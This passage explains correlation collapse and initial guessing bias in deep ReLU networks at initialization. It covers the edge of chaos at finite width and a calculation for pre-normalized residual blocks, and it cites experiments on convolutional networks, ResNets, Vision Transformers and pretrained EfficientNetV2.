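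Such a network is nearly linear in each layer, which limits what it computes at the start of training. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* describes this as a general trade-off, since only a linear network preserves distances exactly. It also finds that the edge of chaos lies at a larger weight variance at finite width than infinite-width theory predicts. Increasing the variance can't stop the collapse in a ReLU network without bias terms, because scaling the weights doesn't change the angles between activation vectors for different inputs.

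### Deep networks in practical use

Most practical deep networks combine skip connections with normalization. In language models such as LLaMA, the normalization comes at the start of each branch. We calculated the effect of this on a stack of wide fully connected ReLU blocks without bias terms, where each block normalizes its input, applies one ReLU layer and adds the result to the running signal. We assumed that each branch adds as much variance as the original input had. The running signal then grows with every block, so the l-th block moves the correlation only 1/(l + 1) as far as a plain layer would. Over L blocks, these fractions add up to about ln L, compared with L for L plain layers.

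After 100 such blocks, two inputs that start at a right angle have a correlation of about 0.64 and get different outputs about 28% of the time. Plain networks reach similar values after three or four layers. The collapse never stops, but it progresses with the logarithm of depth, so at practical depths the prior is far from concentrated on constant functions. The calculation leaves out attention, which mixes information between positions in a transformer and also affects how similar the signals become.

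Experiments suggest that some bias remains in practical architectures. In 2023 Francazi and colleagues found initial guessing bias in untrained convolutional networks, ResNets, MLP-mixers and Vision Transformers on real images. Part of the bias came from the images, whose correlated pixels give different inputs a shared component before the first layer. In the 2025 study, the distributions for CIFAR-10 were close to the theory for random inputs, but those for MNIST, whose pixels are similar across the dataset, deviated more.

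A pretrained network can still favour one class after untrained output layers are added to it. Francazi and colleagues found this with EfficientNetV2, an image network, and the bias was stronger when they added several layers instead of one. This matters most when a model is trained for only a few steps on a new task, because the bias then has less time to disappear.
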